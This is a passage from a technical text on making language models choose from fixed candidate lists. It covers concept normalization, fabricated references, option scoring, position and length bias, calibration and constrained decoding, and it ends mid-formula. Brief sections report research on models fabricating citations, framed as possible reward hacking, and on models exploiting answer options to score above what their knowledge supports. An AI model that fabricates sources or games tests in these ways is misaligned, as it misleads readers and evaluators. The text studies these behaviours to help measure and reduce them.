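These scores are probably a little high, because an expert removed 203 of the original 2,023 phrases as too hard to match, such as "jerky voice" and "legs and arms", and a working system would receive phrases like these too. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted the phrases and assessed which answers were equivalent, which may have helped it beat the stronger GPT-4o, although human experts made the final judgments.

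A language model can also improve the search itself. An index that matches words won't connect "T2DM" to "type 2 diabetes mellitus" unless someone has entered the abbreviation, but a model can write out the full name. In *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models*, Dobbins (2025) had a model suggest up to three other ways to phrase a term. Existing tools searched for the original and the alternatives in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines many medical vocabularies. The model then removed candidates that didn't fit the context.

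Dobbins tested this on 5,523 mentions of diseases and conditions in research abstracts, using four search tools and two older language models. F1 was 7.3 to 21.7 points higher than with the search tools alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo's alternative phrasings increased recall more than those of Vicuna, a small open model, but the systems with Vicuna had higher F1, so finding more candidates evidently accounted for only part of the improvement. The experiment shows that adding a model improves on search alone, but it doesn't test whether choosing beats generating, because Dobbins didn't have the models write UMLS codes freely.

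For the last step, Dobbins compared showing the model all the candidates at once with asking a separate yes/no question about each. Separate questions, with the model writing out its reasoning, worked best in a trial on 1,000 mentions. They take one call per candidate, but they also let the model reject every candidate. Keeping the top search result even after the model had rejected it found more right concepts but let in more wrong ones. Dobbins considered this acceptable because a researcher looking for patients with heart failure can ignore irrelevant codes but will never see a patient whose code is missing, though a billing department would probably decide differently.

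When the query is a whole hospital stay rather than a phrase, text similarity is a poor guide, because a discharge summary doesn't look much like a code description. *Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated ICD Coding* describes a retriever for this case. One network turns a patient's notes and laboratory results into a vector, and another does the same for each code's description and its place in the hierarchy. Training moves each patient's vector closer to the vectors of the codes the hospital assigned and further from those of other codes, so a high similarity should mean that a code fits the patient.

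The hospital had assigned 66.8% of the top three codes that this dual-encoder retriever returned, compared with 62.1% for a classifier that also used both notes and laboratory results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reranked the list, which improved its order. The researchers suggest saving reranking for ambiguous cases because it is slow and expensive, much as Kopanichuk and colleagues used a gate to limit calls. They don't report recall at k, so we can't tell how many assigned codes never reached the reranker. The records also come from a single center's intensive care units between 2001 and 2012, and they use ICD-9, which has far fewer codes than its successor, ICD-10.

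### References written from memory

A model has more chances to make a mistake in a bibliographic reference than in a medical code, because a reference has a title, authors, a journal, a year and often page numbers. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. They searched for each title in DBLP (a computer science bibliography), in Google Scholar and on the web. The share of references they couldn't find ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Hunyuan-A13B, a small model from Tencent.

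Fabrication rates varied widely by subject. DeepSeek's rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in a catch-all category for other topics. Rates varied even more by date. Across all models, 28% of the references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, a year for which the models had little or no training data.

Newer models fabricate references less often, but they still do it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. The passages may be harder than average, because 50 of them were published with a fabricated reference.

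Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate. It declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more often and got every field correct in 54.6% of its responses, the highest share of any model.

Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it got the author list right only about half the time. Typically it named the first author correctly and invented the coauthors. Readers can easily miss this because the title leads them to a real paper, so they have little reason to check the coauthors.

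Asking a model for sources can increase fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked the same models the same questions with and without a request for citations. The request sharply raised fabrication in models that had been trained further as assistants, but not in base models overall. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length doesn't explain the result. The study tested open models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, a builder who writes "cite your sources" in a prompt without giving the model a collection to cite from may be increasing fabrication.

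Having a model check the references afterward is not dependable either. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models 100 published references, half of them invalid. Even with web search enabled, the models classified only 38% correctly on average, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The score may be that low partly because of how the researchers chose the references, but a database lookup avoids relying on the model's judgment.

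### References copied from a database

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) measures what a database contributes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 104 vague citations, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and had to produce a full entry for each. Szeider tested three versions of the setup, running each three times. In the first, the model had only web search. In the second, it could search the DBLP database but wrote the entry itself. In the third, it gave a program the key of the DBLP record it had chosen, and the program fetched the record and wrote it directly to a file, so the model never handled the final text.

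| Outcome | Web search | Database, model writes the entry | Database, program copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every field correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| No paper found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The first three rows add up to the share of cases in which the model found the right paper, about 51% with web search and about 83% in both database versions. The database therefore helped the model find papers, and copying the record had no effect on that. Copying prevented the model from leaving out page numbers or identifiers that were in the record it had just read. With web search alone, the model also changed unfamiliar names into more common ones, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad".

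Every version returned wrong papers about equally often. Szeider attributes these errors to the vague citations, such as "Chaki ieee25", which fits several DBLP records. In ordinary use, the model could ask the user which paper they meant.

The 82.7% depends on favorable conditions. All 104 papers came from DBLP, so the right answer was always in the collection. Szeider also checked the results against DBLP records, so an error in DBLP would have counted as correct. The model still has to type the record's key. If the key doesn't exist, the program reports an error and the model can try again, but a mistyped key that belongs to another paper retrieves that paper.

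Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested a less strict method on 931 papers from four fields. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were given each paper's title and first author, searched the web, and wrote an entry. They got every field right in 50.9% of entries. A program then looked up each paper in publisher databases, and the model revised its entry to match the record. The revision raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right.

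When the model had to search, call the lookup tool and write the entry in one step, it spoiled 4.8%. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that searching and revising should be separate steps. That seems sensible, though the comparison isn't quite even, because the program in the two-step version used the web address or identifier from the benchmark's own data, while the model in the one-step version had to find these itself. Rao and Callison-Burch also built most of the answer key with the same lookup tool, which favors both versions over plain web search.

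### Real papers that don't support the claim

A database record shows that a paper exists and who wrote it, but not that the paper supports the sentence citing it. A real paper can be a valid option and still be the wrong answer because it is irrelevant, and copying its record perfectly makes the error look more trustworthy. Topaz and colleagues didn't test whether the cited papers supported the text, so even the references they counted as fully correct may include papers that have little to do with the passage.

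Szeider cites a 2023 benchmark called ALCE, in which the best systems gave complete supporting citations for only about half of their answers. Models have improved a lot since then, but searching a database first doesn't guarantee that the sources support the answer. Naboulsi cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which search a database of court decisions before they answer.

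Embedding search adds to the difficulty because it finds papers on the same subject regardless of their conclusions. A trial that found a drug effective and one that found it useless may have abstracts that differ by only a few words, and a model that sees only titles can't tell them apart. The builder can instead index passages from the full text, show the model the passage along with the record, and ask whether the passage supports the claim. The model also needs an option to answer that nothing on the list supports the claim, or it will pick the closest match.

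### Stale and biased collections

Collections are most likely to lack new items. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, database lookups failed for 14.7% of recent papers and 10.6% of popular older ones. The models also needed the database most for recent papers, because they couldn't rely on memory. With web search alone, they got 92.7% of fields right for popular papers and 65.0% for recent ones. If a new trial has overturned an older result but isn't in the index yet, a model that must choose from the index will cite the older result, with no sign in the answer that a newer one exists.

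To prevent this, the program should import each release as soon as the maintainer publishes it, and compute vectors for new and changed entries in the same update. Otherwise the collection will contain items that the search can't find. If the builder switches to a different embedding model, the program has to recompute every vector, since vectors from different models aren't comparable. The program should remove withdrawn entries from the search but keep them in the archive so that old answers remain readable. Storing the release date with each answer also helps. After every update, the builder can run a simple test by measuring recall at k on a few dozen of the new items.

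Web addresses need a separate check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the links that ten AI systems gave as sources. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. The researchers looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found no trace of 3% to 13% of all the links, which suggests that those pages never existed. The other dead links had once worked. They made up about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research system, which suggests an outdated search index rather than invented links.

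When three newer models could call a program that tests links, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were confirmed dead. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the same program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. A builder can have the program remove dead links itself, so that removing them doesn't depend on the model using the test results.

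A collection can also contain fabricated references. Xu and colleagues found one to a paper on detecting hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to computer chips. The cited journal never published the paper, but other papers cite it, and Google Scholar creates a record from such citations. If a builder imports that record, the model can select a paper that doesn't exist even though it chooses only from the collection.

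It is hard to say how many such records exist, but the number is growing. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in four large repositories of papers and estimate that nearly 147,000 fabricated references entered these repositories in 2025. They treated a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently, so they would probably have accepted the hardware Trojan paper. A safer rule for a collection is to accept an entry only if it comes from a publisher, a repository that holds the text, or an official maintainer.

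An accurate and current collection can still cover some fields much better than others. When Rao and Callison-Burch searched DBLP for the papers in their benchmark, they found 216 of 247 on artificial intelligence but only 22 of 250 on quantum computing, because DBLP covers few physics journals. A model restricted to DBLP would answer a question about quantum computing mostly from the field's computer science papers. Because every reference would be real, a reader from outside the field would have no reason to suspect that most of the literature was missing. Measuring recall at k separately for each field, language and period reveals such gaps.

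The model's own biases can skew the choice further. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in fabricated references had, on average, 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The valid references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent researchers, though the evidence for this is weaker. If models favor famous names when they write references, they may do the same when they choose from a list, even a balanced one. A builder can test for this by hiding author names and citation counts from the model and checking whether its choices change. The model doesn't need those fields, since the program copies them from the record afterward.

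## Reading the model's choice: classifiers, option scores and letters

Even with a good list of candidates, a program has to find out which one the model chooses. It can let the model write an answer, or it can use the probabilities the model computes for possible answers without having it write one. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in the errors they add, and the same model may choose differently from the same list depending on the method.

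### Four ways to get a choice

A trained classifier turns the input into a vector h and keeps one vector w and one number b for each label. The score of label i is

sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

and a softmax over the scores gives the probabilities. The network can be small, but it needs labeled examples. Gishamer and Arwadi, in *Practical Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of GenAI Systems in Customer Operations*, trained RoBERTa, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it, to sort their company's support tickets into three queues. It reached an F1 of 0.83, while prompting a language model reached 0.52, with or without examples of each queue in the prompt. The company's own vocabulary may explain part of the gap, since its "Routine" queue is the one for very complex problems.

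A language model can instead score the text of each candidate. For a candidate a with n tokens,

score(a) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

A candidate's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce that text when generating freely. To compute it, the program feeds the candidate to the model and reads off the probabilities of its tokens.

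If the prompt shows the candidates with letters, the program only needs the logits z of the letters at the first position of the answer:

p(A) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + …)

Researchers can use the same method to give a forced choice to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations.

Finally, the model can write an answer y in its own words, and the program then takes the candidate most similar to it:

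choice = the candidate a with the highest similarity(y, a)

The similarity can be measured by matching words, comparing embeddings, or having a second model compare the two texts. Chandak and colleagues found that even a model with 1.7 billion parameters was very good at comparing a written answer to a competition math problem with the known right answer. Its agreement with a rule-based checker was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It is probably harder to decide which of ten similar kidney codes is closest to a written answer.

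The table gives the cost in passes, where one pass is one run of the network over a text.

| Method | Passes per case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 1, often through a small network | No output for new labels, few examples of rare ones |
| Score of each candidate's text | 1 per candidate | A common wording beats a better answer with a rare wording |
| Probability of an option letter | 1, if the list fits in the prompt | The order of the options changes the choice |
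| Written answer, then nearest candidate | 1 per token written, plus the matching | The matching finds a "nearest" candidate even when none fits |

Ma and colleagues tested a shortcut that scores any number of candidates in one pass. It takes the model's logits for the first token of the answer, looks up the logit of each token in a candidate, and scores the candidate by the first of these logits, the last, their average or their sum. The sum differs from the text score above because the model rates a candidate's later tokens without the earlier ones as context.

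The shortcuts were much faster. With 94,739 diagnosis codes to choose from, a Mistral model with about 7 billion parameters took 424 seconds per patient to write its answers and 7 to 19 seconds with the shortcuts. Which method was more accurate depended on whether the model could follow instructions. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model got 91.7% on the school science test ARC when it wrote its answers, and at most 39.0% with a shortcut. The base version of Mistral, which often failed to answer in the required form, got 29.3% by writing and 54.4% with the averaged logits.

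So the shortcut can recover knowledge from a model that can't express it, but it is a poor replacement for a working assistant's answer. The experiment covered models of up to 11 billion parameters. It doesn't rank all four methods, because Ma and colleagues scored neither option letters nor the probability of each candidate's full text.

### One meaning, several wordings

Suppose a question asks what people usually keep in a garage, the options are "automobile" and "ladder", and a model writing freely would give "car" a probability of 0.40, "vehicle" 0.12, "automobile" 0.04 and "ladder" 0.10. The three words for a car add up to 0.56, but only "automobile" is on the list. "Ladder" has hardly any synonyms to share its probability with, so it scores higher than "automobile", 0.10 to 0.04. Dividing both scores by their total still leaves "ladder" ahead, with 71% to 29%.

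Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one example, they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It scored "USA" above "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it scored "Canada" higher.

A builder with a list of synonyms can add up their probabilities, which gives the right answer in the garage example. The index that Hier and colleagues made for medical terms contains many synonyms. But no such list is complete, and it is usually simpler to show the model the options. A model is more likely to use the word "automobile" if it has seen it on the list, and labeling the options with letters leaves only one short string per option.

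*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple test of whether synonyms could have changed a choice, which compares the probability outside the list with the gap between the top two options. If the top two have 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 lies outside the list, and even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45. In the garage example, 0.86 lies outside and the gap is 0.06, so the wording can easily decide the outcome.

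When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models lettered options and one solved example, the models put nearly all their probability on the letters, but this didn't always make them more accurate. Two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3, did best when the prompt left out the options, probably because a plain question is more like their training text.

Without letters, the program has to correct the text scores. The prior correction of Holtzman and colleagues subtracts how probable the candidate is anyway:

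corrected score(a) = log p(a | x) − log p(a | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt can be as short as "the answer is:". If "automobile" has a probability of 0.0004 after this prompt and "ladder" has 0.002, the question makes "automobile" 100 times more probable and "ladder" 50 times, so "automobile" gets the higher score. With a fixed list of options, the program can compute the probabilities after the neutral prompt once and store them.

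Bayes' rule explains why this works. The ratio p(a | x) / p(a) equals p(x | a) / p(x), and p(x) is the same for every candidate. The corrected score therefore ranks answers by how probable each makes the question. Since the question has only one wording, its probability isn't split among synonyms. GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30 AM" about one fiftieth of the probability of "it was 3 AM" as a reason why a bar closed. When the researchers instead scored "the bar closed" after each reason, the two probabilities were almost equal.

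Multiplying token probabilities also penalizes longer answers. An answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores 0.25, while an answer of five tokens with 0.7 each scores only 0.17, even though each of its tokens is more probable. Length normalization divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives the longer answer the higher score in this example. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model with each score.

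| Test | Summed log-probability | Divided by length | With prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The prior correction was the best choice on most of the tests that Holtzman and colleagues ran, but not on HellaSwag or ARC Easy. In HellaSwag, the model picks the ending of a passage, and many wrong endings are strange even without the passage. The correction removes that clue. In ARC Easy, the right answer is often a stock phrase, which the correction penalizes for being common.

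The correction is mostly unnecessary for instruction-tuned models. It generally lowered accuracy with the strongest models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, and they recommend showing such models lettered options and not correcting the scores. Those models are now very old, so a builder should compare corrected and uncorrected scores on a few hundred labeled cases.

### The order of the options

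Letters solve the problem of synonyms but make the choice depend on each option's position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using MMLU, an exam with four options per question in 57 subjects. They ran the exam four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. The table gives the difference between the best and worst of the four scores, in percentage points. None of the models ran in an extended reasoning mode, but the prompts for two of the columns asked them to think step by step.

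| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models are less sensitive, and reasoning first usually helps. Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune. The 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese are a reason not to test only in English. Examples in the prompt can increase sensitivity. Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved questions.

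Order matters for longer texts too. When models had to find the one useful document among 20, moving that document changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by 1 to 3 points, depending on the language, and DeepSeek-V4's by 3 to 6.

These differences understate how many individual answers change, because an answer that becomes right cancels out one that becomes wrong. *Maya a1* (2026) counts the changes by rotating the options through every position. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of the items in three small sets. Laya, a model that picks an option without writing any text, changed its answer on 31.7% of 82 items about classes of hardware. A redesign that laid out the options in parallel reduced that to zero. Order sensitivity can evidently be much worse in a specialized selector than in a general language model.

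The usual remedies are shuffling the options and averaging over several orders. Suppose the score of an option is the sum of a part c that depends on its content and a part b that depends on its position. If the program rotates K options through all K positions and averages the scores,

average score(a) = c(a) + (b₁ + … + b_K) / K

The second term is the same for every option, so the position no longer affects the choice. For example, if the right one of two options scores 0.4 higher on content, and position A adds 1.0 to an option's score, the right option has a probability of 80% at A and 35% at B. The model then chooses correctly in only one of the two orders. With averaged scores, the right option has a probability of 60%, so the model chooses it.

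Shuffling the options once per case helps much less than averaging. It keeps a test fair, because the correct option is equally likely to be in any position, but the answer in this example would still be wrong half the time. Averaging takes K passes instead of one, and it cancels the bias completely only if position matters equally for all options, whatever their content.

Shuffling the options can reduce accuracy when they come from a search. A retriever lists its highest-scoring candidate first, so a model that favors the first option benefits from the ranking without evaluating the candidates. Shuffling removes the information in that order. A builder can preserve it by showing the retriever's score next to each candidate before shuffling.

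### Length, and answers without a question

Models also tend to choose longer options. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen MMLU options without adding helpful information, as in "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". Qwen2.5 1.5B's score rose from 60.3% to 89.0% when only the right option was long, and fell to 36.3% when one wrong option was long. GPT-4o's score changed much less, rising from 85.2% to 89.7% in the first case and falling to 83.3% in the second.

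The effect is larger when the model is unsure. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed models photographs, each with four descriptions to choose from. These are the results for birds when the descriptions did not include species names.

| Model | All short | Only the right one short | All long | Only the right one long |
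|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 45.2% | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 66.0% | 44.3% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 65.3% | 80.0% |

The researchers measure the loss from the "all long" column, but a long description also contains more details to check against the photograph. A fairer comparison uses the two columns in which the right description is short. In that comparison, GPT-4o loses about 18 points and o4-mini about 22, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still shows the bias with dog breeds, where it loses about 12 points on the same comparison.

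Blurring the photographs made the bias stronger. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option or having the model eliminate wrong options helped only partly. Separate questions can also lower accuracy. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o got 84.7% of MMLU questions right when choosing among four options, but only 59.5% when it had to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one in separate questions. Random guessing would give 25% in both cases.

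If the list is fixed, the simplest remedy is to rewrite the descriptions once so that they are all about the same length. This is harder when a search assembles the list from several collections, because one may have full definitions and another only names.

A model can also pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three exams. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options. Some of the written reasoning relied on superficial clues, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed what the question had been. When models tried to guess the question on ARC, their guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where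 they chose the right option and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. A high score without the question is therefore not always a sign of cheating.

The small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag cleaned to remove such flaws. The correct answer seems especially easy to identify from the options alone when a language model wrote them, which matters for systems where the model proposes its own options.

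To measure how much the options give away when the model does see the question, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compare its accuracy with a list, A_list, to its accuracy without one, A_free. A model that knew some answers and guessed at random among k options for the rest would score A_free + (1 − A_free)/k. Anything above that is

E = (A_list − 1/k) − A_free × (k − 1)/k

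Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right by writing freely and 80% when given four options. Random guessing on the 40% it doesn't know would bring its score to 70%, so E, the excess over that score, is 10 percentage points. Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, large models that reasoned after seeing the options did considerably better than their free answers would suggest. When models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their free answers.

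E distorts an assessor's results, but it may be a real gain for a builder, provided the options in daily use contain the same information. An easy check is to remove the patient's notes and have the model choose from the list without them. If it still picks the recorded code far more often than chance, it is probably relying on how common or how well described that code is.

### Reading confidence from a closed list

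A doctor or clerk who reviews only the doubtful cases needs to know how sure the model is, which is hard to tell from free text. In the garage example, the model's probability for "car" is 0.40, but its probability for a car under any name is 0.56, so a low probability can reflect the choice of words as much as doubt about the answer. Answering with a letter avoids this problem, because each option has one symbol and the probabilities add up to 1. But they add up to 1 even when every option is wrong, so they show only how confident the model is in each option relative to the others.

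The idea that these probabilities are trustworthy goes back to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), and it still holds for base models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU, each as a base model and as an assistant. They sorted the option probabilities into ten bins and computed the expected calibration error,

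ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where |B_m| is the number of options in bin m, N the total, acc the share of them that are correct and conf their average probability. If a model gives every option in a bin about 90% and only 70% of them are correct, that bin contributes 0.20 times its share of the total.

The base models had calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.10. In their normal chat format, the assistants answered more questions correctly but had calibration errors between 0.11 and 0.42. Between the base and assistant versions of Qwen3 30B, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.2% and calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.137. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this happens partly because developers rarely measure calibration and train for what they do measure.

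Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models express more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears in the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they asked for the confidence. A program can do this automatically, but it takes an extra call to the model.

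*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are also calibrated when they answer freely, if we count differently worded answers with the same meaning as one. This requires grouping the answers by meaning, an extra step that a list of distinct options makes unnecessary.

Builders with labeled cases can correct an overconfident model by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. If there are two options and their logits differ by 3, the top option has a probability of 95%, and dividing by 2 lowers that to 82%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Without labels, builders can use the base version of the same model as the reference, an approach that *BaseCal* (2026) develops further. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which many commercial services don't provide.

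Reasoning before answering reduces the effect of option order, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that it made even base models poorly calibrated on math problems. A likely cause is that the model has already settled on an answer while reasoning, so the final letter gets a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was wrong. A builder who wants both reasoning and a usable confidence score could have the model reason through the case several times with the options in different orders, then use the share of runs that agree as the score. That score also needs checking against labeled cases, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

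## Enforcing the list while the model writes

Option letters and text scores show which candidate a model selects, but many systems need the model to write out the item, often inside a longer text such as a report or code. The builder can instruct the model in the prompt to use only listed items, or have a program block any others as the model writes.

### Naming the options in the prompt

The models that Born and colleagues tested almost never gave an answer outside a list of five options, but models do this much more often when there are more options and the answers are longer. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) tested this on Online-CADCOM, a website that recommends engineering software from an inventory of 82 verified tools. The researchers sent 6,912 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking for things like a workflow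 or a comparison of tools. Some prompts repeated the full list of names several times and told the model to recommend nothing else.

The table shows the share of recommended tools that were not in the inventory. It covers the newer of the two sets of models, run without extended reasoning.

| Added to the request | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.3% | 72.4% | 67.3% |
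| Required JSON format | 85.4% | 82.6% | 77.3% |
| List of names | 2.9% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| List of names, tool descriptions and JSON format | 3.3% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

The list prevented most unlisted recommendations, but far from all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named 19 tools per response on average, so even with the fullest prompt a typical response included two or three that weren't in the inventory. Extended reasoning didn't help.

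Requiring JSON without supplying the names increased errors. The researchers suspect that a mandatory field for the tool's name pushes the model to fill it in, but they didn't test whether allowing an empty field would help. Their program also missed more tool names in ordinary prose than in JSON, which probably explains a small part of the increase.

The study counts every unlisted name as a hallucination, but few of these names were fabrications. The researchers looked up the 197 most frequent ones, and none was an invented product. About 59% of the mentions were real tools that the inventory lacks, such as Altium Designer, and 23% were near misses for listed tools. The rest were generic labels such as "Practical Tips". Nobody checked the rarer names, which made up about a quarter of the mentions, and made-up names are more likely to be rare. Still, this website's main problem was models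 recommending real software that nobody there had verified.

### How a mask works

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for the model to write an unlisted name. For a fixed list, before the model answers, the program splits every entry into tokens and arranges them in a prefix tree, where entries with the same beginning share a branch, as in Smart Reply.

1. The program follows the tokens written so far to a point in the tree. The branches that leave this point are the allowed next tokens.
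2. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, as it would without a list.
3. The program applies a mask, which sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of zero.
4. Softmax also renormalizes the rest, so that the probabilities of the allowed tokens add up to 1.
5. The program draws one of the allowed tokens, or takes the most probable one, and starts again until the model has completed an entry.

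If p is the model's own probability and V is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability q of an allowed token t is

q(t | text so far) = p(t | text so far) / (sum of p over all tokens in V)

In the diabetes example, the three real endings after "E11.2" had probabilities of 60%, 20% and 10%. These add up to 90%, so the mask rescales them to 67%, 22% and 11% to make the total 100%.

The tree must also include the marker that ends an answer. If a list contains both "diabetes" and "diabetes insipidus", the program has to allow that marker after "diabetes", or the model can never choose the shorter entry.

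De Cao and colleagues published GENRE, an early system of this kind, in 2021. It found the Wikipedia article that a phrase refers to by having a model write the article's title, and it used a prefix tree of all the titles to restrict the model to existing ones.

Code and JSON have too many valid forms to list every complete answer in a tree, so the program uses a grammar and an incremental parser. The parser reads the unfinished output and returns the tokens that may come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that this works with any language model as long as the program can see the probabilities of all tokens. If the provider of a commercial model hides them, the builder depends on the provider to apply the mask.

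A mask can also accidentally block the model's usual way of writing a correct code. Suppose the vocabulary contains "22" as a single token, but the tree spells the code with two separate 2s. The mask then blocks the "22" token that the model would normally use. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can lower accuracy significantly, and proposed masks that interfere as little as the grammar permits. Masks may also affect how well a model reasons, depending on when the program switches them on.

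### When the mask changes the answer

Even a perfect mask can make the model choose an answer to which it assigns a low probability. Suppose the list has two entries, AB and CD, each two tokens long. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to starting with A and 0.4 to starting with C. The probability that B follows A is 0.1, and the probability that D follows C is 0.9.

| Answer | Probability when writing freely | Share of the valid answers | Probability under the mask |
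|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| CD | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

At the first step, both A and C can lead to a listed answer, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities. Once the model has written A, only B is allowed, and its probability rises from 0.1 to 1. Without the mask, the model would usually have followed A with something else, and those unlisted answers had a combined probability of 0.54. The mask gives all of that probability to AB, only because AB starts with the same token. If the program always takes the most probable token, it returns AB every time.

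*AdapTrack* (2025) defines a faithful method as one that preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid answers. The model assigns CD six times the probability of AB, so CD should still be six times as probable after the program has ruled out everything else.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in Mixtral 8x7B with a simple task. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, it did so about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Eight of these 17 strings end in 1, but the model now produced one of them only 30% of the time. It started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

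With a short list, the builder can avoid the problem by scoring the full text of every candidate, which gives the 86% and 14% in the table. Numbering the options also works if each number is a single token, because the mask then applies only once and doesn't change the ratios between the options' probabilities. With a longer list, the program can keep several partial answers at a time, as Smart Reply did, and rank them by the model's original probabilities. If it keeps two in this example, it compares 0.06 with 0.36 and returns CD.

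### Correcting the distortion

For grammars, which may allow endless valid outputs, Park and colleagues worked out what the probability of each token should be:

q(t | text so far) ∝ p(t | text so far) × c(text so far, t)

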